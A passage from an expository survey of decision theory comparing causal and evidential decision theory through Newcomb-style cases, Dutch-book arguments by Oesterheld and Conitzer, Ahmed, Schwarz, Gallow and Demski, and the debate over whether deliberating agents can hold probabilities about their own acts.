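Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, do not think this change of mind is a strong argument against CDT. Only a commitment made before the prediction affects what is in the box, so a causal agent has a good reason to value it differently from one made afterwards. Evidential agents change their minds in a similar way if both boxes are transparent. Before looking, such an agent would pay to commit itself to taking one box, because the commitment is evidence that the million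 is there. Once it has seen the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, so it takes both boxes.

### A seller who predicts the buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer's own argument uses two scenarios in which a causal agent gives money away when it could have walked away at no loss. In the simpler one, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy, which means both boxes if she expected him to buy neither. Buyer and seller agree that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no random device that she cannot predict.

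Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains money only if the seller was wrong about him. His expected return is therefore

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

and an EDT agent buys nothing.

For the causal values, let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's credences that the seller expected him to buy the first box and the second box, and p₀ his credence that she expected him to buy neither. The first box contains money with probability 1 − p₁ and the second with probability 1 − p₂. These add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of the boxes has a probability of 0.5 or more of containing $3. Buying that box has a causal value of at least

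0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

which is better than the $0 he gets by declining. He pays his dollar, updates on what he has done, and agrees with the seller that the box is worth 75 cents.

More deliberation would not help him. If he is evenly torn between the two boxes, each still has a causal value of at least $0.50. None of his three acts is ratifiable either, because if he is sure he will buy one box, he prefers the other, and if he is sure he will buy nothing, he thinks both boxes are probably full.

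A defender of CDT could say that a good causal agent would be unpredictable, but it would have to be completely unpredictable, because the seller can profit from any accuracy above one half by changing the prize. If she is right 55% of the time, she can set the prize at $2.10. The causal value of the better box is then at least 5 cents, but the buyer loses about 5.5 cents on average. People are rarely that hard to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller with its source code can predict it perfectly.

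A buyer who chose his box by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict would gain 50 cents on average. But as in Damascus, a causal agent never strictly prefers tossing the coin to the act that looks better. The seller can also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing the coin then causes the boxes to be empty, so a causal agent chooses a box without tossing it and loses money as before.

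### Paying to avoid the offer

So far the buyer loses only in expectation, and causal and evidential theorists disagree about which expectation is right. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a choice that makes the loss certain. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts and that together guarantee a loss.

The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will not make the offer if he pays her $0.20. She has not tried to predict whether he will pay, and he can't bind himself on Monday to any choice on Tuesday.

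The buyer knows that if he doesn't pay, he will buy a box on Tuesday. He may not know which one, but he thinks that whichever he buys will have only a 0.25 probability of containing money. Refusing to pay is therefore worth −$0.25 to him, and paying is worth −$0.20. So he pays and is certain to lose 20 cents, although he would have lost nothing if he had refused both offers.

Between Monday and Tuesday, the buyer learns nothing about what is in the boxes and loses no influence over them. On Monday he predicts Tuesday's purchase just as an onlooker would, so he takes into account that he will tend to pick an empty box. On Tuesday he treats the purchase as an intervention, so his calculation ignores the correlation between his choice and the boxes' contents. Abram Demski's betting argument exploits the same gap between how an agent values an act in advance and when choosing it.

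If the buyer intervened on his whole policy on Monday, he would not pay the 20 cents, because refusing and then buying the better-looking box would seem to be worth at least $0.50. He would then buy that box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average. Given what he will do on Tuesday, he loses less by paying on Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that an agent who used EDT on Monday but knew it would use CDT on Tuesday would pay too. The sure loss therefore comes from Tuesday's choice, and anyone who thinks that buying a box is rational can also defend paying to avoid it.

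One possible change to CDT is to have the buyer follow, on Tuesday, the policy he would have committed himself to on Monday. He would then keep his 20 cents, because refusing both offers is better than paying to opt out, whatever the boxes contain. But the change makes no difference if whether to buy a box is his only decision. It can also make an important choice depend on whether the agent had a trivial choice earlier. Suppose that an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If it has to follow the policy it would have committed itself to at its first decision, it takes one box, but it would take two if it had not had the peppermint decision.

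Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest letting the buyer hold several sets of credences at once, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second box is probably empty. If he judges each act by the credences that give it the lowest expected value, he buys nothing, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* reaches a similar result without a sure loss. An agent must enter one of two rooms. The first contains $35. In the second, the agent may take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that contain $100 between them. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to take one of the boxes, it put the $100 in the other. If it expected the agent to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. The causal values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more. A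 causal agent in this room therefore never takes the envelope and almost always ends up with an empty box.

An agent that knows it will take an empty box in the second room chooses the $35 instead of entering, though it could have had $40 for certain in that room. Spencer thinks a rational agent would never prefer a guaranteed $35 to a choice that includes a guaranteed $40. Like Oesterheld and Conitzer, he does not blame the earlier decision, since an agent that is going to take an empty box is right to stay out of the second room. But a rational agent would have no such reason to stay out.

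If the agent intervened on its whole policy, it would enter the second room, since "enter and take the better-looking box" has a causal value of at least $50. Spencer doesn't think this fixes CDT, because someone deciding between two rooms can choose only which room to enter. The agent would also do worse this way, since it would probably come out with nothing.

### Ahmed's argument from single acts to sequences

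*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2021) sets out Arif Ahmed's attempt to use sequences of choices to undermine the argument for two-boxing. The simplest argument for two-boxing relies on the principle that you should not choose an act if you know it would leave you worse off than some alternative you can identify. Ahmed claims that whatever supports this principle also supports a sequential one, that you should not make a sequence of choices if you know in advance that it would leave you worse off than some alternative sequence you can identify. He then describes a case in which CDT violates the sequential principle.

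The case begins with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise. The agent is almost certain that the forecast is right. After choosing, but before seeing inside the opaque box, it must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

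| Choice and bet | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

An agent that predicts its later acts first works out how it will bet. It will still trust the predictor when it bets, so it will bet that the forecast was right. Given this bet, taking one box is better if the agent is confident that the forecast was one box ($125 against $25), and taking two is better if it is confident that the forecast was two ($25 against −$75). CDT seems to allow either choice, as long as the agent then bets that the forecast was right.

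Both of these sequences are dominated, because each pays $50 less than another sequence whatever the forecast was. Taking one box and betting on a correct forecast pays less than taking two boxes and betting on a wrong one, and taking two boxes and betting on a correct forecast pays less than taking one box and betting on a wrong one. Ahmed concludes that a causal theorist who accepts these results no longer has any motivation for the principle about single acts, and so loses the simplest argument for two-boxing.

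### Which premises causalists reject

Schwarz accepts that CDT violates the sequential principle but denies that the principle about single acts supports the sequential one. He argues that you should avoid acts you know to be worse than an alternative because you should do as well as you can in your present situation, in which you don't control your later acts. He compares these later acts to another agent's. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone.

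The agent would have to change both its choice and its bet to get from "one box, bet it was right" to the sequence that dominates it. At the first stage, it can only switch to two boxes, and it knows that it would still bet that the forecast was right and end up with $25. At the second stage, it can only change the bet, and it expects the new bet to lose, so it never can collect the extra $50.

More control could even make this agent poorer. In Schwarz, *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, the agent may also toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor foresees the agent's choices perfectly but can't foresee how the coin lands. If the agent had to settle both stages at once, the only policy it could choose without then preferring another would be to toss the coin and bet against the forecast, which is worth $75 if the two forecasts are equally likely. If it makes the choices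 separately, it can take one box, bet that the forecast was right, and collect $125. Schwarz thinks an agent that can bind its later choices should not do so here. In the Newcomb problem with a prediction still to come, that ability was worth $979,000.

Spencer, though a critic of CDT, gives a similar reply for a version in which the agent is certain to lose money. The transparent box now contains $10, and the opaque box contains $50 if the forecast was one box and a $50 debt if it was two. The bets are as before. Taking one box and betting against the forecast guarantees a $25 gain, while taking both boxes and betting on the forecast guarantees a $15 loss. A causal agent that starts out thinking the two forecasts equally likely takes the guaranteed loss.

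Spencer treats the agent at the two stages as two players, each using their own credences to judge the whole sequence. If the predictor is 90% accurate, the causal values are as follows, with the earlier player's first.

| | Bet it was right | Bet it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One box | −25, 55 | 25, 25 |
| Two boxes | −15, −15 | 35, −45 |

The earlier and later players face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, the earlier player does better by taking two boxes, and the later player does better by betting on the forecast. Spencer finds neither choice irrational, so he doesn't think an agent is irrational just because someone can exploit it over time.

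He points out that this defence does not work for his two rooms. If the agent thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box, then at each stage he values taking a box at $50, the envelope at $40 and the first room at $35. At both stages he ranks everything in the second room above the first room, yet he still chooses the first. Similarly, on both Monday and Tuesday, the buyer who pays to avoid Tuesday's offer judges that refusing both offers is a better policy than paying. The comparison with two prisoners therefore explains some of CDT's losses over time, but not the losses in these two cases.

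In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz gives a different answer to another of Ahmed's cases. Pressing a button pays $1 if the predictor forecast that the agent would not press it, and costs $1 if the forecast was that the agent would. Afterwards, the agent may accept a bet that wins $0.50 if the forecast was right and loses $1.50 if it was wrong. An agent that presses and then accepts the bet loses $0.50 whatever the forecast was. Ahmed argues that CDT recommends doing both whenever the agent's credence that the predictor forecast pressing is above one half.

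Here Schwarz denies that CDT leads to the loss, because the agent should revise its initial credence about the forecast as it deliberates. If it becomes sure that it will not press, it expects to win 50 cents from the bet and sees no reason to change its mind. Becoming sure that it will press also seems stable but leads to a loss of 50 cents. Schwarz favours the best stable state, so he thinks the agent should refrain, whatever its initial credence. This won't satisfy more permissive causal theorists.

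Schwarz has a second suggestion for them. Suppose the agent is sure that it will press and that the predictor foresaw this. If the agent refrained after all, it might still believe that the forecast was "press", and would then refuse the bet and end up with $0. Pressing would no longer look best, so the conclusion would be unstable. Schwarz is challenging the assumption that the agent would still trust the predictor after doing something it hadn't expected to do.

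In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow accepts that a causal agent can make a series of choices that another series dominates. In his example, the agent tells an assistant which of three boxes, A, B or C, to take. A predictor has already forecast which box the assistant will end up taking, and is right with probability 0.8. It left the forecast box empty, put $100 in the next box in the cycle A, B, C, A, and put a bill for $100 in the one after that. Once the agent has named a box, the assistant offers to take the next one in the cycle instead for $60, and rules out the third.

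If the agent has named A, switching to B raises its causal value by $70 whatever probabilities it assigns to its own acts, so the agent pays the $60. The same happens if it starts with B or C, even if it knows the offer is coming. The box it ends up with is worth $0 on average, so it loses $60 on average. It could have had the same box for free by naming it at the start and refusing to switch.

A causal theorist cannot explain this loss the way two-boxers explain theirs, by saying that other agents found more money in the boxes. Gallow notes that an agent who was indifferent between the boxes would face the same offers and lose nothing on average. Schwarz, replying to Gallow in the comments on his post about dynamic consistency, called the case "still worrying".

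Gallow replies that we should not judge agents who can't bind their later selves by the outcomes of their sequences of choices. He compares the agent's loss to a tragedy of the commons, in which people who each act rationally ruin a shared resource. Likewise, the agent acts rationally at each moment, but its choices together cost it $60.

He adds that evidential agents also do worse than causal ones in some sequences, and describes an evidential agent that pays to control its own later choice. The agent plays a version of Newcomb's problem for an orphan named Oliver, who can see into the boxes. One box has a conditional value of $90. The other has a conditional value of $20 but always contains $10 more than the first. If Oliver says what he sees, the agent will take the box with the extra $10, whatever he reports. The agent would rather not know, and will give up $60 of Oliver's money to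 keep him quiet, because the remaining $30 is more than $20.

Some philosophers reject the picture of separate selves and hold that an agent who has formed the best available policy is rationally required, other things being equal, to carry it out. Gallow points out that causal and evidential theorists alike can avoid such losses by adopting this view, or reject it and accept the losses.

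## Conditioning on "I take this action" and the case for it

The causal calculation needs one credence for each state, and in a self-referential setting that credence moves with the agent's expectations about itself. The proposed repair uses a separate set of credences for each act. To evaluate an act a, the agent goes through three steps:

1. It supposes that it takes a, and adds this to everything else it believes.
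2. It updates its whole model on that claim, including its credences about predictions, about agents who think as it does and about its own later choices.
3. It calculates the expected utility of a with the updated credences.

The agent then returns to its original credences and repeats the steps for the next act. Once it has a number for every act, it takes the act with the highest number.

That number is V(a), so the procedure is EDT, applied with a model that has the agent in it. If acts c₁, c₂ and so on could follow a, then

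V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) Σⱼ P(cⱼ | a, s) u(a, cⱼ, s)

This is the causal formula for an agent that predicts its later acts, with P(s | a) in place of P(s). The agent still chooses only its present act and forecasts the rest. It will also use conditional values for those later choices, so its forecasts are different. The buyer paid 20 cents on Monday to avoid Tuesday's offer because he knew he would otherwise buy a box. A buyer who conditions on each act knows that he will buy nothing on Tuesday, so he keeps his 20 cents.

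### Why conditional values stay still

Suppose that deliberation changes the agent's credences from P to P′ but leaves its credence in each state given each act as it was, so that P′(s | a) = P(s | a). Then

V′(a) = Σₛ P′(s | a) u(a, s) = Σₛ P(s | a) u(a, s) = V(a)

No act probability appears in these sums, so V(a) stays fixed when the act probabilities change, whereas the causal value is an average weighted by those probabilities and can change with them.

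The case of the man in Damascus shows why P(s | a) can stay fixed while P(a) changes. If he thinks he is 20% likely to go to Aleppo, his credence that he goes and Death is there is 0.198. If he comes to think he is 60% likely to go, that credence rises to 0.594. Dividing each credence by the probability that he goes gives 0.99 both times. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, notes that an agent can always redistribute its act probabilities in this way, as long as they all stay positive.

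The agent therefore has to evaluate its acts only once. When it finds that staying has the higher conditional value, it may become nearly sure that it will stay, but this doesn't change either conditional value. In the causal calculation, the agent has to evaluate its acts again after becoming nearly sure that it will stay.

The proof doesn't cover acts with probability zero, for which P(s | a) is undefined. It also fails if, while deliberating, the agent learns something that bears on the state independently of the act, since P(s | a) may then change. And it assumes that the utilities don't depend on the act probabilities.

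Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a rebel, Bob, for whom that last assumption could fail. If someone puts the probability that Bob will do something at 50% or more, he doesn't do it, and if they put it lower, he does. Askell suggests that Bob might enjoy defying predictions, including his own. Suppose he likes tea and coffee equally, but gets an extra unit of utility from whichever drink he thought he was less likely to choose. If he gives himself a 30% chance of choosing tea, V(tea) is 1 and V(coffee) is 0. As he leans towards tea and his credence passes one half, the two values swap. Conditioning doesn't stop the cycling here, because the payoff depends directly on the act probability.

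### Damascus and the twins

In Damascus, the conditional value of staying is 0.01 and that of going is −0.09, so a man who conditions on his own act will stay, whatever he initially expected to do. He will also turn down the ticket that costs 0.1 and pays 1 if he survives, because its conditional value is −0.09.

One might feel that the agent has ignored something, since once he has decided to stay, he is nearly sure that Death is in Damascus and that Aleppo is safe. Conditioning removes the ratifiability test, which staying still fails. The defence is that 99% of the people who set out for Aleppo because they think it is safe meet Death there.

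For the twin prisoner's dilemma, suppose that the twins' choices match 95% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. With the payoffs given earlier,

V(cooperate) = 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.85

V(defect) = 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.20

so an agent that conditions cooperates. If k is its act probability for cooperating, its credence that the twin cooperates is 0.05 + 0.9k, and the causal values are

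U(cooperate) = 0.15 + 2.7k

U(defect) = 1.2 + 3.6k

Both values rise as the agent becomes more inclined to cooperate, but the value of defecting is always higher by at least 1.05. The causal recommendation was therefore stable, and the argument from stability gives no reason to replace it. Defending cooperation here requires a different argument for using V.

Cooperating is also better only if the twins' choices are fairly strongly correlated. If the choices match with probability m, then V(cooperate) is 3m and V(defect) is 5 − 4m, so m must be above 5/7, or about 71%. Gaifman warns against inferring such a figure from the twins' similarity alone. Two identical coins, tossed in separate rooms, will land heads about equally often over many tosses, but the result of one toss doesn't help predict the other. He thinks that establishing even a small correlation would take a long series of matching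 choices, with the results hidden from the players until the end.

Gaifman's comparison fits twins whose choices vary randomly and independently, but fits two copies of a deterministic program much less well. If both copies have the same input, the agent may not know what the program will do, but it knows that both copies will do the same thing.

### Demski's betting argument

Abram Demski offers a more general argument for using conditional values. He tries to show that an agent whose causal and conditional values for an act differ will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. His original version uses Death in Damascus with a free journey and a nearly perfect forecast. A causal agent at the balance point thinks each city has a 50% chance of being safe.

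When the agent chooses a city, it can also make a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if it survives. Because the bet is part of the decision, the agent evaluates it causally and expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so it takes the bet. Immediately after the choice, the bookmaker offers the agent 0.5 to take on a debt of 3, payable if it survives. Having acted, the agent is now nearly sure that it will die, so it accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel out, and the agent loses 0.5 whether or not it survives.

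Foreseeing the second deal doesn't help the agent. The bookmaker offers it whether or not the agent took the first, so the side bet is still worth an extra 0.5 by the agent's causal calculation.

Demski later revised the argument to cover any act for which U and V differ. The bookmaker now makes the first offer just before the decision and the second during it.

*Before the decision, the agent prices bets by its ordinary credences.* Suppose that V(a) is greater than U(a). The bookmaker sells the agent a contract that is void unless the agent takes a. If it does take a, the contract pays the utility it actually gets minus U(a), and if this is negative, the agent pays the bookmaker. Given that the agent takes a, it expects a utility of V(a), so the contract is worth

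P(a) × (V(a) − U(a))

to it. The bookmaker charges 2d, which is a little less than this. If U(a) is greater than V(a), the bookmaker reverses the payments.

*During the decision, the agent prices bets using the same credences it uses to choose.* The bookmaker now offers to buy the contract back for d, so the agent can combine each act with either selling or keeping the contract. If the agent considers taking a, it calculates causally that a's expected utility is U(a), so the contract is worth U(a) − U(a) = 0 and selling is better. If it considers any other act, the contract is void and selling is again better. The agent therefore sells the contract whichever act it takes, and has lost d.

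In Newcomb's problem, an agent equally likely to choose either option gives one-boxing a causal value of $500,000 and a conditional value of $990,000. Suppose it can buy a contract that applies only if it takes one box, paying it $500,000 if the box is full and costing it $500,000 if the box is empty. Before deciding, the agent values the contract at 0.5 × $490,000 = $245,000, so it will pay $200,000 for it. During the decision, the agent thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty, even supposing that it takes one box. The contract now seems worthless to the agent, so it sells it for $100,000.

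An agent that used conditional values at both stages would not have to lose. If it took one box, it would value the contract at $490,000 and keep it.

*The act has a positive probability.* If P(a) were zero, V(a) would be undefined and the agent would pay nothing for a contract certain to be void. For the same reason, the loss shrinks as the act becomes less probable. The agent pays at most P(a) times the gap between U(a) and V(a), and the bookmaker keeps half of that payment. In Newcomb's problem, this limits the loss to 490,000b(1 − b), where b is the act probability of taking both boxes. The limit is $122,500 when b is 0.5, $44,100 when b is 0.9 and $4,851 when b is 0.99.

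Demski accepts that a gap between the two values is easier to defend for an improbable act. In a traditional Dutch book argument, any sure loss shows irrationality. But he is also interested in reasoners with limited computing power, who can't avoid every small loss and should mainly avoid unbounded losses.

P(a) must be the same with or without the contract, and buying the contract must not influence the later choice. Demski thinks this assumption is harmless mainly because the contract is worth nothing to the agent during the decision, so it gives the agent no reason to take or avoid a.

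Unlike the original argument, the revised one fails against an agent that foresees selling for d what it buys for 2d, because that agent will refuse to buy. The bookmaker can fix this by returning to the original design and offering d, during the decision, to any agent that takes on the reverse of the contract, whether or not it has bought the contract. The reverse costs nothing by the causal calculation, so the agent always accepts. An agent that foresees this will buy the contract beforehand to cancel the liability, and will lose d for certain.

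### Objections to the bets

Several readers objected that the bets may change the decision. One described an agent choosing between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth −10. A cosmic ray that scrambles the agent's circuits lowers its payoff by another 1,000, and the agent practically never goes right unless a ray hits it. U(right) is then about −10 and V(right) about −1,010. To exploit this gap, the bookmaker would have to offer the agent about 12 for going right unharmed. But going right would then be the better act, so it would no longer be a sign of a cosmic ray.

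Demski replied with much smaller bets. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, the agent will pay a millionth of a unit beforehand for a bet that pays 2 units if a ray hits it and it goes right. While choosing the left path, it will sell this bet for a tenth of a millionth of a unit. He admits that smaller bets aren't a complete answer. He suggests that different laws of probability may apply to acts one can influence, but he doesn't know what those laws would be.

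Another reader asked where the agent's uncertainty about its acts comes from. Designers sometimes make learning agents take every act with some small probability so that they try everything. Such an agent chooses only which act gets the remaining probability. It may plan to take b and sell the contract, but if chance makes it take a instead, it hasn't sold the contract and may collect on it, so it has no sure loss. Demski agrees, but answers that CDT is supposed to give good advice to every agent, and here it recommends a losing combination. This reply weakens the argument somewhat, since its force came from the agent actually losing money.

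The same reader pointed out that the agent's causal values may change between the bet and the decision. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem buys a contract on two-boxing while it considers one-boxing and two-boxing equally likely. If it takes both boxes, the contract pays $501,000 minus whatever it finds in them. By the time it acts, it is sure it will take both boxes, so it expects to find $11,000 and values the contract at $490,000. It keeps the contract and has no sure loss. Demski answers that his argument concerns only acts that still have a positive probability just before the decision.

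This answer weakens the argument against CDT. A causal agent that deliberates as Joyce recommends becomes practically certain that it will take both boxes. It then assigns two-boxing the same value as EDT does and differs only on the value of one-boxing, which it is sure it will not do. The argument is stronger in Damascus, where a causal agent remains undecided until it acts. Demski also thinks that real agents rarely know exactly what they will do.

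Demski rejects the suggestion that the agent has learned something by the time it sells, because it makes no observation between the two offers. Even if it did learn which act it was taking, it would sell no matter which act that was, so it should have known not to buy. The bookmaker has no inside information either, because it needs only U(a), V(a) and P(a), which the agent also knows.

Demski's argument doesn't require a causal agent to believe the probabilities it uses to compare acts. This answers the further objection that the agent never believes them, because CDT is a rule for choosing and not for believing. If the agent has to accept or refuse a bet as part of its decision, it is choosing whether to take the bet, so CDT applies to the bet as well.

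He thinks an agent may still ask what would happen if it took each act, but for any act it might really take, its answers should match its conditional expectations. He doesn't conclude that everyone should adopt EDT.

### Other reasons to condition, and a caution

Oesterheld and Conitzer construct a sure loss without having the agent bet on its own acts, so the worry about such bets doesn't affect their argument. Another argument comes from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which a sleeper wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the first waking. On waking, "thirders" give heads a credence of 1/3 and "halfers" give it 1/2. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a sure loss for causal agents who are thirders, using a generalised version of the puzzle. Christopher Hitchcock had already constructed one for causal agents who are halfers, so a causal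 agent can face a sure loss with either credence.

According to the paper, CDT goes wrong by letting the values of outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence its choice. Suppose that in Death in Damascus, Death is a perfect predictor, survival is worth $1,000 and the journey is free. The man knows he will die in whichever city he chooses, but his causal calculation still gives at least one city a value of $500 or more, because the two values always add up to $1,000. Conditioning on his act gives survival no weight. However, conditioning doesn't protect an agent from every Dutch book, since Rachael Briggs has constructed one for evidential agents who are thirders.

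Demski also argues that an agent that conditions will agree with its earlier self, provided that its payoffs depend only on the acts it actually takes. We can picture everything the agent might do and observe as a branching tree. If h is a situation it may reach and c is an act available there, choosing c affects only what happens further along that branch. Seen from earlier on, c contributes

P(h) × V(c | h)

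to the agent's expected utility, where V(c | h) is the conditional value that c will have once the agent is in h. P(h) is the same for every act available in h, so the agent ranks these acts in the same order before and after it gets there.

In the Newcomb problem, if the prediction has not yet been made, an agent that conditions on its own act expects to take one box even without binding itself to do so. It would therefore gain nothing by binding itself, whereas a causal agent would pay up to $979,000 to be bound. This argument fails if both boxes are transparent, because what the agent would do on seeing a full box affects whether it ever sees one.

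This is a better argument for conditioning than the observation that one-boxers get rich. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a dynamic choice in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. He points out that for almost any two theories, there are cases where one does better on average than the other.

### Whether a deliberating agent has act probabilities

The account of shifting causal values, the stability proof and Demski's bets all assume that an agent can have probabilities for its own acts while it is deciding. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn deny that it should have them. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) bases his argument on the prices at which such an agent would bet.

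Suppose the agent can do a or b and prefers a. Someone offers it a bet that pays $10 if it does a. The agent can combine either act with accepting or refusing the bet, and at any price below $10, the best combination is to do a and accept. Its fair price for the bet is therefore $10. If its credence is the fair price divided by the prize, it is certain that it will do a.

Levi also holds that an agent must regard each of its options as a serious possibility. An agent that is certain it will do a does not regard b as a serious possibility, so b is not an option. The same reasoning excludes every act that the agent shouldn't choose. A rule of rational choice would then never exclude anything, because the only acts available would be the ones it permits. Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent should have credences about its options.

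He doesn't say that having act probabilities would be incoherent. An agent could have them as long as it didn't use them to calculate expected values, but then they would be useless in its deliberation. Spohn's argument against them also relies on their being useless.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, examines these arguments critically. According to Levi, he objects that an agent may be ready to do *a* and take the bet without being ready to take the bet on its own. An agent with any doubt that it will do *a* should be wary of paying nearly $10 for a chance of $10. Levi replies that if doing *a* while holding the bet is really an option, the agent has no room for such doubts, and that if it doesn't control whether it does *a*, it isn't deliberating.

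Even if Levi is right about the price, it may not measure a credence. The agent will pay almost $10 because it can make sure it wins the bet, not because it was already certain of winning. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, similarly objects that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. The absurd result seems a better reason to give up the betting test for acts than to give up credences about them.

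Joyce also thinks we can't make sense of human agency and freedom unless agents can form beliefs about their own acts while deliberating. He says that these beliefs play no part in justifying the act, and that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a bad argument. Askell quotes his explanation that act probabilities "wash out" of the expected utility calculation in both CDT and EDT.

The stability proof shows this for V, but it is less obviously true of U. The causal value of staying in Damascus is 0.01 + 0.98q, where q is the man's act probability for going to Aleppo, so the value changes as q changes. Joyce's own later account of deliberation depends on such changes. The two positions are compatible if the man uses q only as evidence about where Death is. He then reasons that if he is likely to go, Death is probably in Aleppo, rather than that he should stay because he is likely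 to go.

Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, goes further and holds that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own acts. Their beliefs about an act they can take immediately are closely tied to the causes of that act, so they can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation between acts and states. He uses this against Jeffrey, who had come to doubt that people in Newcomb problems could see themselves as choosing freely. If Joyce is right, these problems are real decisions. He also thinks they are counterexamples to EDT.

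Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, argues that deliberating agents can have credences about their options. If they couldn't, gaps in their credences would be common. Such gaps cause trouble for the usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio, and for the updating rules and the definition of independence that rely on it.

Arif Ahmed considers a weaker demand, which allows act probabilities but requires a deliberating agent to treat its acts as evidentially independent of the past. In Newcomb's problem, P(full | one box) would then equal P(full), so EDT would recommend two boxes. According to Schwarz, the best argument Ahmed finds for this demand concerns a gambling addict deciding whether to gamble. Her history of giving in is evidence that she will do so again, but not a reason to gamble. If "what will I do?" and "what should I do?" are the same question for a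 deliberating agent, then her history can't be relevant to either.

Ahmed answers that "I will gamble" can express a prediction or an intention, and only the intention has to be insensitive to facts that give the addict no reason to gamble. Schwarz also rejects the argument, because the two questions have different answers for anyone who doubts their own rationality. He also considers the addict's case largely irrelevant. In Newcomb's problem, the hypothesis that the predictor foresaw one-boxing makes it likely that the agent will take one box. But it gives the agent no reason to do so, and the agent need not treat it as one.

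Part of the dispute may be about words. Liu and Price, in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, argue that Levi's thesis holds if credences are betting dispositions, as in Frank Ramsey's account, but fails under a trivial extension of that account. They think Joyce accepts effectively the same thesis under another name, and disagrees with Levi's side mainly over how to use "intention", "prediction" and "belief".

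### Gaifman's acyclicity principle

Gaifman reaches conclusions like Levi's and Spohn's by comparing choices with the liar paradox. We can't work out whether "this sentence is false" is true, because every attempt leads back to the sentence. Gaifman thinks reasons for a choice can be circular in a similar way.

In one of Gaifman's examples, Adam can take one box and get $10, or take two and get $20. Mr Z, who always keeps his word, promises him a $100 bonus if he acts irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, so Adam is tempted to do it for the bonus. But taking one box in order to collect $110 would be rational, so he would lose the bonus. If he takes both boxes in the hope of being irrational, the same thing happens. Gaifman concludes that the promise can have no place in Adam's deliberation and that he should take the $20.

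Another example is closer to Death in Damascus. Eve is thinking of lending money to Clive. Cassandra, an excellent judge of people, warns her that he probably won't repay it, but predicts that Eve will lend it anyway. Eve combines Cassandra's opinion with her own, weighting Cassandra's by how accurate she has been. At a weight of 80%, lending has an expected utility of −0.86, so Eve should refuse. But refusing would falsify the prediction and reduce the weight on Cassandra's opinion to, say, 70%, at which lending has an expected utility of 0.36 and Eve should lend. Lending would confirm the prediction and raise the weight, which would make lending look bad again.

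Gaifman avoids the circularity by not letting Eve use her present choice as evidence about an expert whose advice she is using to make that choice. She should ignore the second prediction, heed the warning and keep her money.

His general principle is that an agent's reasons for an act may refer to the available acts, but not essentially to the fact that the agent chooses them. He makes an exception for what the choice tells other people, as when someone meets a friend at the airport so that the friend will know she chose to come.

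An agent's estimate of how likely it is to choose an act refers to the choosing, so the principle excludes act probabilities from deliberation. It also excludes credences from which the agent could work them out. In Newcomb's problem, P(full) is 0.99 − 0.98b, where b is the agent's credence that it will take both boxes, so an agent with a credence of 0.5 in a full box must also have b = 0.5. Gaifman therefore requires the agent's acts to be probabilistically independent of any event that the agent thinks its choice has no bearing on.

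If "no bearing" meant "no causal influence", P(s | a) would equal P(s) for every state, so V would equal U and conditioning would change nothing. Gaifman usually decides by causation whether a choice has a bearing on something, but he makes an exception for Newcomb's problem and takes one box. His player has played many rounds and watched others play, and one-boxers have nearly always found the large sum. He thinks she can't honestly say that her choice has no bearing on what is in the box, even though someone filled it before she chose.

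He is stricter about the twins. He rejects the argument "we reason alike, so if I choose to cooperate, he will too" because it refers to the player's own choosing. The argument also undermines itself, since a player who concludes that the twin will cooperate does better by defecting. He would accept an argument for cooperating based on facts that made matching choices likely, if the player could state those facts without mentioning anyone's reasons.

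The principle therefore allows conditioning wherever the agent judges that its choice bears on the state. Gaifman bases that judgement on the record of past rounds, while a causal theorist would base it on the direction of causation. The principle doesn't determine which of them is right.

### What follows if there are no act probabilities

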